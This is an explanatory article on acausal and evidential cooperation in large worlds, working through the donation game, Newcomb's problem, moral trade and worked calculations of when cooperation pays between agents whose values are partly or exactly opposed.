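# When acausal cooperation with agents who hold opposed values helps or harms one's own values

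## What is acausal cooperation, and when are values opposed?

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who have no causal contact with each other, so they cannot exchange messages, make threats or punish cheating. An agent here is anything that makes choices in pursuit of goals, such as a person or a civilisation. Such agents may still reason alike, in which case one agent's choice is evidence about what the others choose. If the evidence is strong enough, an agent may have a reason to help strangers it will never meet, because if it decides to help, they are more likely to help too. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of rational choice, and to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The case for cooperating is harder to make when the strangers want things the agent dislikes. Helping them then takes effort and also advances goals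 the agent dislikes, and the help they give one another may also harm what the agent values.

### The donation game

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies this idea to agents in distant parts of a very large universe. The paper begins with a game that twenty players play once. Each player gets the same letter and must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to the others. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's own payoff. Every player cares only about her own bank balance.

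| | The other 19 all send C | The other 19 all send D |
|---|---|---|
| She sends C | $38 | $0 |
| She sends D | $43 | $5 |

If k of the other players send C, a player receives 2k dollars for sending C and 2k + 5 dollars for sending D. Sending D is better by $5 whatever k is, so game theorists say that D dominates C. Yet each player receives only $5 if all twenty send D, compared with $38 if all twenty send C. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure with two players.

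Now suppose the other nineteen players are exact copies of the first, reading the same letter in the same surroundings and deciding by a deterministic process. She has no causal influence on them, and D still dominates. But she and her copies cannot choose differently, so the only outcomes left are $38 if they all send C and $5 if they all send D. This is the prisoner's dilemma with copies (some writers say twins), and Oesterheld concludes that the rational choice is C.

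Small differences between the copies, such as a forgotten childhood memory or a different typeface in the letter, hardly affect the argument. But the more the players differ in how they think, the less a player can infer about the others' choices from her own. Let p be her influence on another player, defined as P(C|C) − P(C|D), which is how much more likely that player is to cooperate given that she cooperates than given that she defects. "Influence" here does not imply causation. If p is the same for all nineteen, sending C raises the number of other cooperators she should expect by 19p, each worth $2 to her, and costs her $5. Her expected gain is therefore 38p − 5 dollars. With copies, p is 1 and she gains $33. At p = 0.5 she gains $14. Below about p = 0.13 she expects to lose money, and at p = 0 she loses $5.

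The probabilities in that formula are a player's own degrees of belief, not frequencies from past games. Suppose two machines have both sent C a thousand times. The record shows no correlation between them, since neither ever varied. But someone who knows they run the same program and has not yet seen the output should treat one machine's output as excellent evidence about the other's.

Oesterheld took the game from a real experiment. Hofstadter (1985) describes in *Metamagical Themas* how he wrote to twenty friends in 1983 and offered them a prisoner's dilemma for real money, each against the nineteen others. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He hoped they would reason that if logic alone settles the question, it settles it the same way for everybody, just as two students who separately divide 507 by 13 both get 39. On this argument, all rational players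 will make the same choice, so each need only ask which choice is better for her if everyone makes it. He called this superrationality. Most of his friends did not accept it. Of the first seven whose answers he recounts, five defected, and one of the two who cooperated had flipped a coin.

Those replies show how much weight Hofstadter's version puts on its assumptions. It needs the players to be rational in the same sense, to know this of each other, and to face a question with exactly one rational answer. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similar ways of deciding, which come in degrees, and admits that even on receiving such a letter he would not treat his own decision as nearly settling everyone else's. (Whether real agents with different goals think alike at all is a separate matter, and a difficult one.)

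Even if one player's reasoning determines what everyone does, a player named Dennis can't expect everyone to adopt the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to favour Dennis, but each has the same motive to favour themselves. If Dennis exempts himself, a player named Dana will probably exempt herself by the same reasoning, and they will all defect.

### Three theories of choice

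Decision theorists disagree about whether the player facing her copies should send C. A causal decision theorist judges an act by what it causes. Her letter doesn't change anyone else's, so she sends D, whether the other players are copies or strangers. Sidney Nagel, one of Hofstadter's friends, reasoned that his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' answers as fixed.

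An evidential decision theorist judges an act by how well she should expect to do given that she performs it. She takes into account any evidence her choice provides about the other players, whatever its source. She sends C to her copies, and to less similar players if 38p > 5.

A functional decision theorist asks what would follow from each possible output of her decision procedure. If all twenty players are copies running the same procedure, its output determines all twenty letters, so she sends C. When the players are only similar, she has to know how closely their procedures match hers, and there is no agreed method for working that out. Superrationality does not depend on choosing between the evidential and functional views because, as Oesterheld says, it works under most decision theories that look beyond causal effects.

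The two views give different advice, or seem to, in a type of case that critics have long used against evidential reasoning. Suppose 90% of people who chew gum die young of throat abscesses, compared with only 10% of those who don't. A second study finds that a gene is responsible. It makes people like gum and also makes them prone to abscesses, while the gum itself protects a little. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. A naive evidential reasoner gives up gum because chewing is evidence of having the gene, even though chewing lowers the risk of death, which looks absurd. A functional decision theorist chews, since no output of her decision procedure can alter her genes. Oesterheld defends cooperation by arguing that the correlations in the gum case and the donation game have different origins. The gene influences the decision from outside, whereas the players'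 decisions in the donation game agree because the same reasoning produces them. He adds that a careful evidential reasoner may chew as well. The gene presumably works through an unreflective craving, so a decision made after reading the study is little evidence of whether one carries it. That defence seems fair, though it assumes the gene works this way.

Philosophers have debated this mostly through Newcomb's problem, which Spencer describes in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection of the same title. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday, a very reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box unless she foresaw that the agent would take both. The causal answer is to take both, because the money is already in place or it isn't, and both boxes together contain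 $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The problem closely parallels the donation game, with the predictor in the role of the copies.

More philosophers favor the causal answer than the evidential one, though not a majority. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, the latest poll of professional philosophers in that series, show 39% for two boxes and 31% for one among the 1,071 who answered. Another 31% gave some other reply, and 714 people skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Decision theorists favor two boxes more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same data, shows that 73% of the 48 decision theorists take both boxes and 21% take one. The survey had no question about prisoner's dilemmas with copies, but Oesterheld notes that some writers find the evidential answer more compelling there than in Newcomb's problem.

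Evidentialists reply that their choices earn more money. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, while people who take both leave with $11,000. In the donation game with copies, groups that cooperate collect $38 per person and groups that defect collect $5. Evidentialists argue that causal decision theory must explain why its followers reliably end up poorer, and know beforehand that they will. Causal decision theorists answer that each person who took both boxes got all the money available to her, and was unlucky to meet a predictor who pays people for choosing badly. Neither side has persuaded the other, and calculating the payoffs can't settle the dispute alone because they disagree about which calculation is relevant.

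Causal decision theorists can also reach cooperation if they learn of the situation early enough. Suppose a player learns tonight that she will be copied while she sleeps and that the copies will be her fellow players tomorrow. If she can bind herself tonight to send C in the morning, perhaps by self-hypnosis, she causes all the copies to send C, so she should do it on purely causal grounds. This method works only with agents who will descend from her, which excludes an agent on the far side of the universe who was not copied from anyone here.

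### Why a large universe matters

Superrationality alone gives people on Earth little reason to cooperate. They usually know a lot about each other already, so a person's own decision adds little evidence about what others will do, and close similarity in reasoning is probably rare. Oesterheld therefore adds a second premise, that the universe is vastly larger than the part anyone can observe. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a summary of his argument on the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) blog, points out that light from more distant regions has not had time to reach us since the big bang, so the lack of any sign of them is no evidence that nothing is there. A large enough universe contains many agents, some of whom think about problems like this one much as people here do. The total effect of these correlations can then be large even if each one is weak. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents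 have no correlation with us, and that if we cooperate, each of the others is only 1% more likely to cooperate. If there are a billion of these others, that means ten million additional cooperators. He called the result multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), which is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

Agents who are too far apart to interact can cooperate by each promoting the other's values in their own world. In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or foster a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Somewhere else, an agent who loves art and interesting events lives in a world that is already as interesting as she could wish, but contains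 a lot of misery that she could easily relieve. If each agent promotes the other's values, both do much better by their own.

This cooperation requires the agents to care about what happens in places they will never see. The first agent gains from the second one's generosity only because suffering matters to her wherever it occurs. A person who cares only about her family, or her planet, gains nothing from distant cooperation and loses nothing if it fails, so she has no reason to take part. Many ethical theories treat location as irrelevant to value, as CLR observes, so this condition is not unusual. In the same summary, CLR acknowledges that other questions remain unsettled. If the universe is infinite, the total good and bad in it may be infinite whatever anyone does, which makes it hard to rank any acts at all. This problem affects every theory that adds up value across the world, including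 ECL.

People often confuse ECL with acausal trade. In acausal trade, two parties simulate each other's decision procedures, and each checks that the other will cooperate if and only if it cooperates itself. ECL involves no simulation, because the agent's own decision is its evidence about what others will decide.

### Opposed values

The players in the donation game have conflicting interests but not opposed values. Each would like the others to use their moves to benefit her, but none of them minds when someone else's balance goes up. Oesterheld assumes the same indifference when he calculates how much cooperation is worth. He takes goals to be "orthogonal", meaning that a benefit to one value system is on average neutral for every other. This assumption is a convenient starting point, and the rest of the subject depends on what happens when it fails.

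Values are opposed when one agent counts as a loss, wholly or in part, what another counts as a gain. Go back to the agent who reduces suffering and the lover of art. Wars, loneliness and mortal danger make good stories, as Oesterheld remarks, and a lover of interesting events might want some of them to be real. To the other agent they are exactly what should not exist. Their opposition is partial, because a society of contented painters would please one and not offend the other. For exact opposition one has to imagine cruder creatures. One wants as many bells as possible to ring, the other wants as few as possible, and neither cares about anything else. Every peal is then a gain for the first and an equal loss for the second. The degree of opposition, θ, runs from 0 for indifference to 1 for this extreme. (The word "equal" assumes that one can compare gains between agents on a common scale,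 which is itself contested.)

Opposed values are easy to confuse with competition for resources. Suppose a forester wants forests, an astronomer wants observatories, and both claim the same hillside. Every hectare one gets is lost to the other, so they may fight bitterly over it. If the astronomer got a hillside in another galaxy instead, the conflict would end, because the forester only objected to losing the land. But if the forester thinks observatories are an abomination wherever they are, her values are opposed to the astronomer's, and moving the observatories to another galaxy would not make the outcome any better for her.

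Agents without causal contact cannot take anything from each other, so only the second kind of conflict can arise between them. They still face a limited form of the first, because resources used for another agent's values are unavailable for their own. If the forester gives a hectare to an observatory for the astronomer's sake, that hectare has no trees. CLR mentions both kinds of loss when describing what happens if all agents defect: they miss opportunities, and in some cases the projects of others directly damage what they care about. Conflict on Earth is thus an uncertain guide to how opposed two distant agents would be, because most disagreements about values here are accompanied by fights over money and territory.

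### Helped or harmed, compared with what?

Whether cooperation helps or harms an agent's values can depend on which baseline we compare the outcome with. One comparison is between a world where everyone cooperates and one where no one does. In the donation game, each player gets $38 in the first world and $5 in the second, so each is $33 better off when everyone cooperates. This comparison shows whether the whole arrangement is worth having, but a player cannot use it to decide what to do, since she cannot choose between those two worlds unless the others are her copies, or close to it.

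How she compares cooperating with abstaining depends on her decision theory. A causal decision theorist holds the others' letters fixed, so C costs her $5. An evidential decision theorist lets her expectations about the others change with her own choice, so her expected gain from C is 38p − 5 dollars, which ranges from a loss of $5 when p is 0 to a gain of $33 when p is 1.

In the donation game, the others' cooperation is worth $38 to her whatever she does herself. It raises her payoff from $0 to $38 if she sends C and from $5 to $43 if she sends D. This value matters even to a convinced causal decision theorist, because other agents may cooperate acausally whether or not she thinks they are right to. As long as everyone is indifferent to everyone else's goals, the cooperation of others cannot hurt her.

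When values are opposed, cooperation can leave someone worse off. A woman who received no letter might detest what the recipients buy with the money, so that she loses the equivalent of $1.80 each time a player sends C. If all twenty cooperate, she is $36 worse off without having made any choice. If she is instead one of the twenty, with the same dislike, she also collects $2 from every other player who cooperates, so each of them leaves her 20 cents better off. But if everyone cooperates, including her, she receives $38 and loses $36, which leaves her with $2, while universal defection would have left her with $5. She would prefer that the others cooperate while she defects, which would bring her $8.80. Whether she can expect that depends on how closely their decisions follow hers.

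## What can two sides gain when their values conflict?

Two agents can both gain from cooperating only if some achievable outcome is better for each of them than what they would get otherwise. For the twenty copies in the donation game, universal cooperation was such an outcome. The link between their decisions helped them reach it but did not create it. When values conflict, there may be no such outcome.

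### Exact opposition

The two creatures that disagree only about how many bells should ring have opposite utility functions, u and −u. If the first prefers outcome X to outcome Y, then u(X) > u(Y), so −u(X) < −u(Y) and the second prefers Y. This holds for every pair of outcomes, so no outcome is better than another for both of them.

Two agents with exactly opposed utility functions, u and −u, cannot both gain, even under uncertainty. Each agent weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, and the average of −u is always the negative of the average of u. A link between their decisions only changes the probabilities, by making it more likely that both cooperate or both defect. Any resulting increase in one agent's expected utility is an equal decrease in the other's. Even if the two always make the same choice, mutual cooperation cannot be better for both than mutual defection.

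This result holds even without a common scale for comparing the creatures' feelings. Game theorists call a two-player game strictly competitive if any change of strategies that raises one player's expected payoff lowers the other's. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou prove that every such game can be made zero-sum by multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant, which turns them into the exact negatives of the other's. A bell-hater with feelings a thousand times stronger than the bell-lover's is therefore no easier or harder to cooperate with than one whose feelings are equally strong.

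The theorem covers strategies that involve chance, which matters because two agents can rank outcomes in opposite orders without being exactly opposed. Suppose one outcome is worth 10 to the first agent and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second, and a third is worth 7 to each. The agents disagree about every pair of outcomes, but both prefer the third to a coin toss between the other two, which is worth only 5 to each. In *Moral Trade*, an article on deals between people with different moral views, Ord (2015) plots each option as a point whose two coordinates are its worth to each party. Opposed views make the points slope downward. Under exact opposition, the points all lie on one downward-sloping straight line, so no option is better for both parties than any other.

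Agents with exactly opposed values may both expect to gain from the same plan if their beliefs differ. The bell-lover might support melting down the old bells and casting new ones because it expects more ringing, while the bell-hater supports the plan because it is sure the new bells will crack. Each expects to gain according to its own probabilities, but at most one of them can be right. If they came to agree about the new bells, one of them would withdraw its support. Ord makes a similar point about shares, many of which change hands only because buyer and seller disagree about future prices.

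### Partial opposition

In most conflicts, both sides can still gain something. The following example is original to this reference. Two agents live too far apart to interact. Each can use her resources either to defect, making 1 unit of her own good, or to cooperate, making m units of the other agent's good. Each values the total amount of her own good, wherever it is, minus θ times the total amount of the other's.

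If both defect, there is 1 unit of each good, and each agent's payoff is 1 − θ. If both cooperate, there are m units of each good, and each agent's payoff is m(1 − θ). Each agent therefore gets (m − 1)(1 − θ) more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. With m = 3, the payoffs are as follows.

| θ | Both defect | Both cooperate | Gain from mutual cooperation | She cooperates, the other defects |
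|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −5 |

Cooperation triples each agent's payoff at every θ below 1, but the payoff without cooperation shrinks as θ rises, so the gain shrinks too. At θ = 1 the values are exactly opposed and the gain is zero. Above 1, each agent dislikes the other's good more than she likes her own, so making more of both goods leaves both agents worse off. An agent who cooperates alone ends up with none of her own good and m + 1 units of the other's. As θ rises, she gains less from mutual cooperation and loses more if she cooperates alone, so she needs a closer link between the two decisions before cooperating is worth the risk.

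Agents with θ above 1 can still both gain by leaving their resources idle, if that is an option. At θ = 1.25, for example, each gets −0.25 if both defect, but 0 if neither makes anything.

The two agents may also dislike each other's goods to different degrees, say θ₁ and θ₂. Adding a units of the first agent's good and b units of the second's benefits both if a > θ₁b and b > θ₂a. Some amounts satisfy both conditions whenever θ₁θ₂ is less than 1. Suppose θ₁ is 1.5 and θ₂ is 0.4, which gives a product of 0.6. Two more units of the first good and one more of the second leave the first agent 0.5 better off and the second 0.2 better off, each on her own scale. The first agent gains even though she dislikes the other's good more than she likes her own. The test also avoids comparing one agent's feelings with another's, because each θ describes a trade-off within a single agent's values. (How the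 two should divide a gain is a harder question, and there the comparison may matter.)

### The true prisoner's dilemma

Neither agent in this example needs to feel any sympathy for the other. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* that the usual story, in which two selfish criminals decide whether to testify against each other, obscures this. Most people cannot really imagine being that selfish and feel some loyalty to the confederate, so they are already inclined to look for a way to make both stay silent.

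His alternative is meant to rule out sympathy between the two sides. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. To produce it, humans must work with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe and can turn the substance into paperclips. The two sides meet only once. Each has one chance to seize more of the substance, but doing so destroys some of it.

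| | The maximiser cooperates | The maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | No lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Yudkowsky chose the numbers to make it seem outrageous to give up a billion lives so that a machine can have two paperclips. The humans sincerely want to defect while the paperclip maximiser cooperates. But they also prefer saving two billion people to saving one billion, and the maximiser prefers two paperclips to one, so both sides do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

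These payoffs match the earlier illustration with m = 2 and θ = 0 if we count in billions of lives for the humans and in single paperclips for the maximiser. The humans object only to losing the medicine, not to paperclips, so the two sides are competing for a resource but are indifferent to each other's goals. If each paperclip were also as bad to the humans as losing θ billion lives, mutual cooperation would be worth 2 − 2θ to them and mutual defection 1 − θ, so they would still prefer mutual cooperation at any θ below 1.

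The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that a payoff table should already include everything the players care about, including what happens to the other player, and that textbooks explain this. Yudkowsky replied that the explanation has little effect until people see a case where the numbers match what they want. Hanson's principle implies that if people find a bargain repugnant in itself, their repugnance belongs in the table, and it may be strong enough to make mutual defection the better outcome for them. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, notes that offering people money to give up something they hold sacred seems to make them less willing to compromise, although they will more readily trade one sacred value for another. Yudkowsky lets readers decide how they would play, and he points out in the comments that he never said he would defect.

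### Where the gains come from

Mutual cooperation benefits both agents in these examples because m is greater than 1, so each can produce more of the other's good than of her own. In Oesterheld's thought experiment about two "Maximizer Monarchs", however, m is 1. A queen wants only paperclips and a king wants only staples. They rule separate universes, use the same decision algorithm and have a hundred tons of steel each. Every ton of steel that the queen turns into staples is a ton she can't turn into paperclips, so neither monarch gains from cooperating.

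Oesterheld calls this interaction zero-sum, although neither monarch minds what the other makes. If the monarchs use all their steel, more paperclips always means fewer staples, so they are in the same position as the two bell creatures. But if the queen acquired a machine that was unusually good at making staples, the monarchs would have something to trade, whereas no machine could make trade possible between creatures whose values are exactly opposed.

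In a second version, which Oesterheld uses to illustrate "below-zero-sum" tradeoffs, each monarch becomes more efficient at making a product the more of it they make. Suppose x tons of steel yield x²/100 units. A monarch can then make 100 units of one product, or 25 units of each. If both divide their steel equally, the two universes together contain 50 units of each product instead of 100. This compromise leaves each monarch with half as much of what they wanted, so they would do better to ignore each other.

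Oesterheld expects zero-sum interactions to be rare, partly because most resources are better suited to some goals than to others. An agent has a comparative advantage in making a good if she gives up less of other goods than someone else would to make it. For example, an agent surrounded by empty space might give up little to create the wilderness that a distant agent wants, while the distant agent has plenty of the energy that the first one needs.

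Comparative advantage can also be a reason to keep to one's own goals. The queen has practised making paperclips and may not know exactly what kind of staples the king likes. Oesterheld also imagines civilisations of mathematicians who value only new and interesting theorems, and who are so good at finding them that outsiders have almost nothing to offer. In that case, m is well below 1. But he argues that agents rarely have a strong advantage at their own goals, because agents with different goals often pursue the same broadly useful means, such as money and political influence. This is more convincing for acquiring resources than for using them, since having money doesn't help an agent know what a stranger would want built with it.

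Diminishing returns are another source of gain. For the suffering reducer in Oesterheld's earlier example, returns had diminished within her region but not across regions, so relieving misery in a distant world was still worth a lot to her. If she only wanted total relief to pass some threshold, and her own world had already passed it, help from elsewhere would be worth nothing. Some agents might have increasing returns. Tomasik describes one for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of the available matter M is worth M²/4 to this agent, while a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2, so the agent would rather gamble than share. He thinks such agents are rare.

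Finally, a single outcome may serve both sets of values. Oesterheld's example is a society whose citizens are both happy and virtuous. Tomasik gives an example in which the values are partly opposed. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. The two sides are evenly matched in a race to control the first artificial general intelligence, which will let the winner impose its values everywhere. Winning is worth 100 to each side and losing is worth 0, so each expects 50. They could instead agree to eliminate 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots that do not suffer. Tomasik suggests this might be worth about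 60 to each side.

Distant agents do not race each other, but the same numbers apply if each side already controls one of two equal regions. If each side follows only its own values, it gets 100 from its own region and nothing from the other. If both adopt the compromise, each gets 60 from each region, or 120 in total. The robots matter most here, because they provide the spectacle of wildlife that some ecologists want without the suffering that the welfarists object to. So how opposed two value systems are in practice depends partly on what their holders can build.

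Gains from such mixtures are limited. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, an essay on how future societies might cooperate on moral goals, considers a lover of pleasure and a lover of freedom who each control a galaxy and value their good in proportion to its amount. Even if they find a kind of society that gives each of them 99.999% of the greatest possible value in both galaxies, neither can do more than double what she would have had alone. A hundredfold gain would need a society that was nearly ideal by a hundred different standards. (The threefold gain in the illustration is possible because each agent is better at making the other's good than the other is.)

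### Cancelled campaigns and shared goods

Opposed agents may do better by giving up the contested goods and producing something else. Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal by Ord that charities on opposite sides of the gun control or abortion debate should cut some of the spending they direct against each other and give the money to a cause they both support. Ord's later article treats this as one kind of moral trade, which he defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

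In his example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. A colleague points out that the two donations will roughly cancel out. Both approve of Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity, so they agree to send it the $2,000 instead. Each would rather fund their own side unopposed, but both prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam to making donations that cancel out.

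Their plans need not match exactly. If Christopher had intended to give $10,000, he could cancel $1,000 against Rebecca's donation and send the remaining $9,000 to his side. If his charity were twice as effective as hers, he could match her with half as much money. They may also disagree about which charity is more effective. If each thinks a dollar does twice as much for their own side as for the other, each will value the two $1,000 donations together as $500 for their own side. By Ord's calculation, both should still agree to the trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. Even someone who thought the other side's money achieved nothing should agree if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than half as much good. Overconfidence can therefore prevent a trade that would benefit both sides. In the bell example, it made both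 sides welcome a plan that could benefit only one.

The trade depends on both parties valuing Oxfam's work or some other good. If Rebecca and Christopher cared only about gun laws, sending $2,000 to Oxfam would be worth no more to them than the stalemate. If one valued Oxfam's work and the other detested it just as much, they would be in conflict over the donation too. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) describes deals between Democrats and Republicans, or between pro-life and pro-choice advocates, as turning zero-sum games into positive-sum ones. These games must be zero-sum only with respect to the contested issue, because no exchange of commitments could benefit both parties if their complete utility functions were exact opposites.

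Suppose each agent in the earlier illustration can also make 1 unit of a third good, a shared one worth s per unit to each of them. If both make it, each gets 2s instead of the 1 − θ from mutual defection, a gain of 2s − 1 + θ. Unlike the gain from making each other's goods, this gain grows as the agents become more opposed, because mutual defection is then worth less to them. With s = 0.4, each agent loses 0.2 at θ = 0, gains 0.3 at θ = 0.5 and gains 0.8 at θ = 1. Making each other's goods with m = 3 would gain each agent 2, 1 and 0 at the same values of θ. The shared good is the better choice when θ is above about 0.73.

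In practice, people rarely cancel their campaigns. Before the 2012 election, a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main American parties and send the matched money to charity. It went offline before making any trades, Ord presumes because of unresolved legal questions. Tomasik suggests that each side may overestimate its own effectiveness, that opposed organisations may do other work that doesn't cancel out, and that some donors may mainly want to show which side they are on. Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle. Each party has to believe that the other will keep the agreement and wasn't going to do the same thing anyway. Distant agents can't check either, so they can rely only on the link between their decisions. Ord also acknowledges that a trade that is good for both parties may be worse by the values of people outside it.

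With more agents, the gains from a shared good can be much larger. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Suppose each person values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. If everyone chooses the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of it, which is worth a thousand times as much to her as one galaxy of simulations. Even when the owners can communicate, each has an incentive to fill her own galaxy with simulations and leave the shared good to the others. Forethought argues that ECL removes this incentive for agents whose decisions are linked.

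The essay assumes that each person is indifferent to everyone else's simulations. If people disliked them, they would gain more by switching to the shared good, as Rebecca and Christopher did. But Forethought acknowledges that people's values may diverge so completely that they share no goals. The essay's conclusion also depends on people's preferences, because some people might devote a fixed fraction of their resources to shared goods however much good each dollar did, and cooperation would not lead them to spend more.

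## How strongly must decisions be linked before cooperation pays?

Even when mutual cooperation is better for both agents than mutual defection, an agent who cooperates accepts a guaranteed loss in exchange for a better chance that the other will cooperate too. Whether that is worth it depends on how much she loses by cooperating, how much she gains if the other cooperates, and how much her cooperation raises the chance of that.

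### Two agents

Suppose an agent loses l by cooperating, because she gives up something she could have done for her own values, and gains g if the other agent cooperates. She expects g × P(C|C) − l if she cooperates and g × P(C|D) if she defects. Cooperating is better when

g × [P(C|C) − P(C|D)] > l.

The difference in brackets is her influence, p. The benefit she receives must therefore exceed the benefit she forgoes divided by p.

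If each agent is 80% likely to make the same choice as the other, whichever choice that is, p is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For an agent to benefit from cooperating, the other's cooperation must then be worth more than 5/3 of what she gives up by cooperating. If they match only 60% of the time, p is 0.2 and the other's cooperation must be worth more than five times what she gives up. At 50%, her choice is no evidence of the other's, and no benefit is large enough to justify cooperating.

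An agent may have no influence over another agent that is very likely to cooperate. If the other cooperates nine times in ten whatever she does, p is zero. She then does best by her own values to defect, because she is just as likely to get the other's help either way.

The essay *A Case for Cooperation* looks for such a threshold in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects are held in separate cells. Each serves one year if neither informs on the other and two years if both do. If only one informs, that one goes free and the other serves three years. Staying silent adds one year to a suspect's sentence whatever her partner does, and her partner's silence takes two years off it. She should therefore stay silent if p is above 0.5, meaning they have more than a 75% chance of choosing alike. An economist friend of the author's called this motivated reasoning, because the suspect wants her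 partner to stay silent and so persuades herself that he will do as she does. The author replies that the policy wins because it gives both players the best expected result. That reply works only if their decisions really are linked, and the suspect has to estimate p from evidence about how the two of them think, not from the length of the sentences.

The rule also assumes that the other's cooperation is worth the same to her whether or not she cooperates, which isn't true in one common version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The other's cooperation is therefore worth 3 to a cooperator and 4 to a defector. If q is the probability that the other cooperates when she defects, she should cooperate only if p exceeds (1 + q)/3. That threshold is 0.33 when q is 0 and 0.4 when q is 0.2.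 Once q reaches 0.5, no possible value of p is high enough. Oesterheld argues that the assumption will hold more often for distant agents, because what one does in her own region doesn't change what the other's act is worth. He mentions exceptions, such as an agent who wants at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere and has no use for a second.

### The effect of opposition

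Nothing so far allows for an agent who dislikes what the other wants. To include this, take the two agents from the earlier illustration, each of whom can make 1 unit of her own good or m units of the other's. Each counts a unit of the other's good as a loss of θ. (The thresholds with θ in this section, like the illustration, are original to this reference.) An agent who cooperates gives up 1 unit of her own good and creates m units of a good she dislikes, so she loses 1 + θm. If the other cooperates, she gains m units of her own good, and there is 1 unit less of the good she dislikes, so she gains m + θ. Putting these into the two-agent rule gives

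p > (1 + θm)/(m + θ).

| θ | Minimum influence, m = 3 | Minimum chance of matching, m = 3 | Minimum influence, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 77% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 86% | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 93% | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 97% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The more opposed the values, the more closely the decisions must be linked. Opposition adds θm to the loss but only θ to the gain. At θ = 1 the total loss equals the total gain, so even exact copies would only break even.

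Two agents can therefore both prefer mutual cooperation and still have good reason to defect. With m = 3 and θ = 0.5, each would be 1 unit better off if both cooperated than if both defected. But if they are 80% likely to match, an agent who cooperates should expect to gain 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1 and lose 2.5, leaving her 0.4 worse off than if she had defected.

Making the agents more productive helps only up to a point. As m grows, the threshold falls towards θ, but for any θ below 1 it never reaches θ. Each additional unit an agent makes for the other sets her own values back by θ, while the additional unit she hopes for in return is worth p to her on average, so exchanging more can't help unless p is greater than θ. If p is 0.6, cooperation is beneficial at θ = 0 when m is above 1.7, at θ = 0.25 when m is above 2.4, and at θ = 0.5 when m is above 7. At θ = 0.6, no value of m is high enough.

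Opposition instead lowers the threshold when each agent replaces the unit of her own good with a unit of the shared good, worth s to both. She loses 1 − s by switching. If the other switches, she gains s + θ, because she gets the shared good and avoids the harm from the other's. The threshold is (1 − s)/(s + θ), which falls as θ rises. With s = 0.4, the minimum influence is 0.67 at θ = 0.5 and 0.43 at θ = 1. When θ is above about 0.47, switching to this shared good requires less influence than making each other's goods with m = 3. Bitter opponents might therefore call off their campaigns against each other even when their decisions are too loosely linked to make promoting each other's causes worthwhile.

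### More than two agents

An agent can benefit from cooperating even if the agent she helps can't help her. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024), an introduction to ECL, describes three agents who reason very similarly and know it. A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. If A thinks of her decision as one between keeping and giving, it is evidence about what C will do, because C's decision can be described the same way. By the two-agent rule, A should give if her influence on C is above 1/7, B if her influence on A is above 1/4, and C if her influence on B is above 2/5.

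Having many agents may not make up for a weak link to each, and a calculation by Oesterheld shows why. He imagines n agents whose choices always agree and who are indifferent to each other's goals. Each can produce u units of value for herself or v units for each of k agents picked at random. If they all help, each can expect to receive kv, so helping is better when kv > u. This condition doesn't depend on n, because a larger population has more helpers but also more agents to help. If an agent's influence on each of the others is only p, helping gains her roughly pkv in a large population. The donation game is more favourable to weak links because each cooperator benefits all nineteen others, so k is 19.

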